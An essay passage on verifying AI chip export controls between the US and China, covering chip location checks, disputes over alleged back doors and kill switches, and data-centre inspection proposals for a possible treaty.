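American proposals to stop smuggling increasingly rely on the chips themselves. The security think tank CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

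On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either. The summons may have served partly to steer buyers towards Huawei.

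The fear was still reasonable, because American senators had introduced a bill requiring location checks that May. Research on verification gives Chinese officials more grounds for it, because four of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include kill switches. A device that lets an international body stop a forbidden training run might also let Washington stop a Chinese bank's computers, unless China had helped design it and held some of the keys. American tracking under the controls is likely to make such a joint design harder to negotiate.

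Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by monitoring the building instead of the chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use around the clock, with measurements of power and network traffic and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. These methods could also cover Huawei's chips, which will not carry American security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still unclear whether the methods would work in every case.

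Much of this equipment is not yet finished. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He also says that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

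Marsh suggests that the two countries begin by letting each other inspect their large data centres, without limiting what anyone trains. Neither country would need to buy or sell chips. But Washington would have to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres full of chips that it does not let China buy, and Beijing would have to show American officials how many of its chips had arrived illegally.
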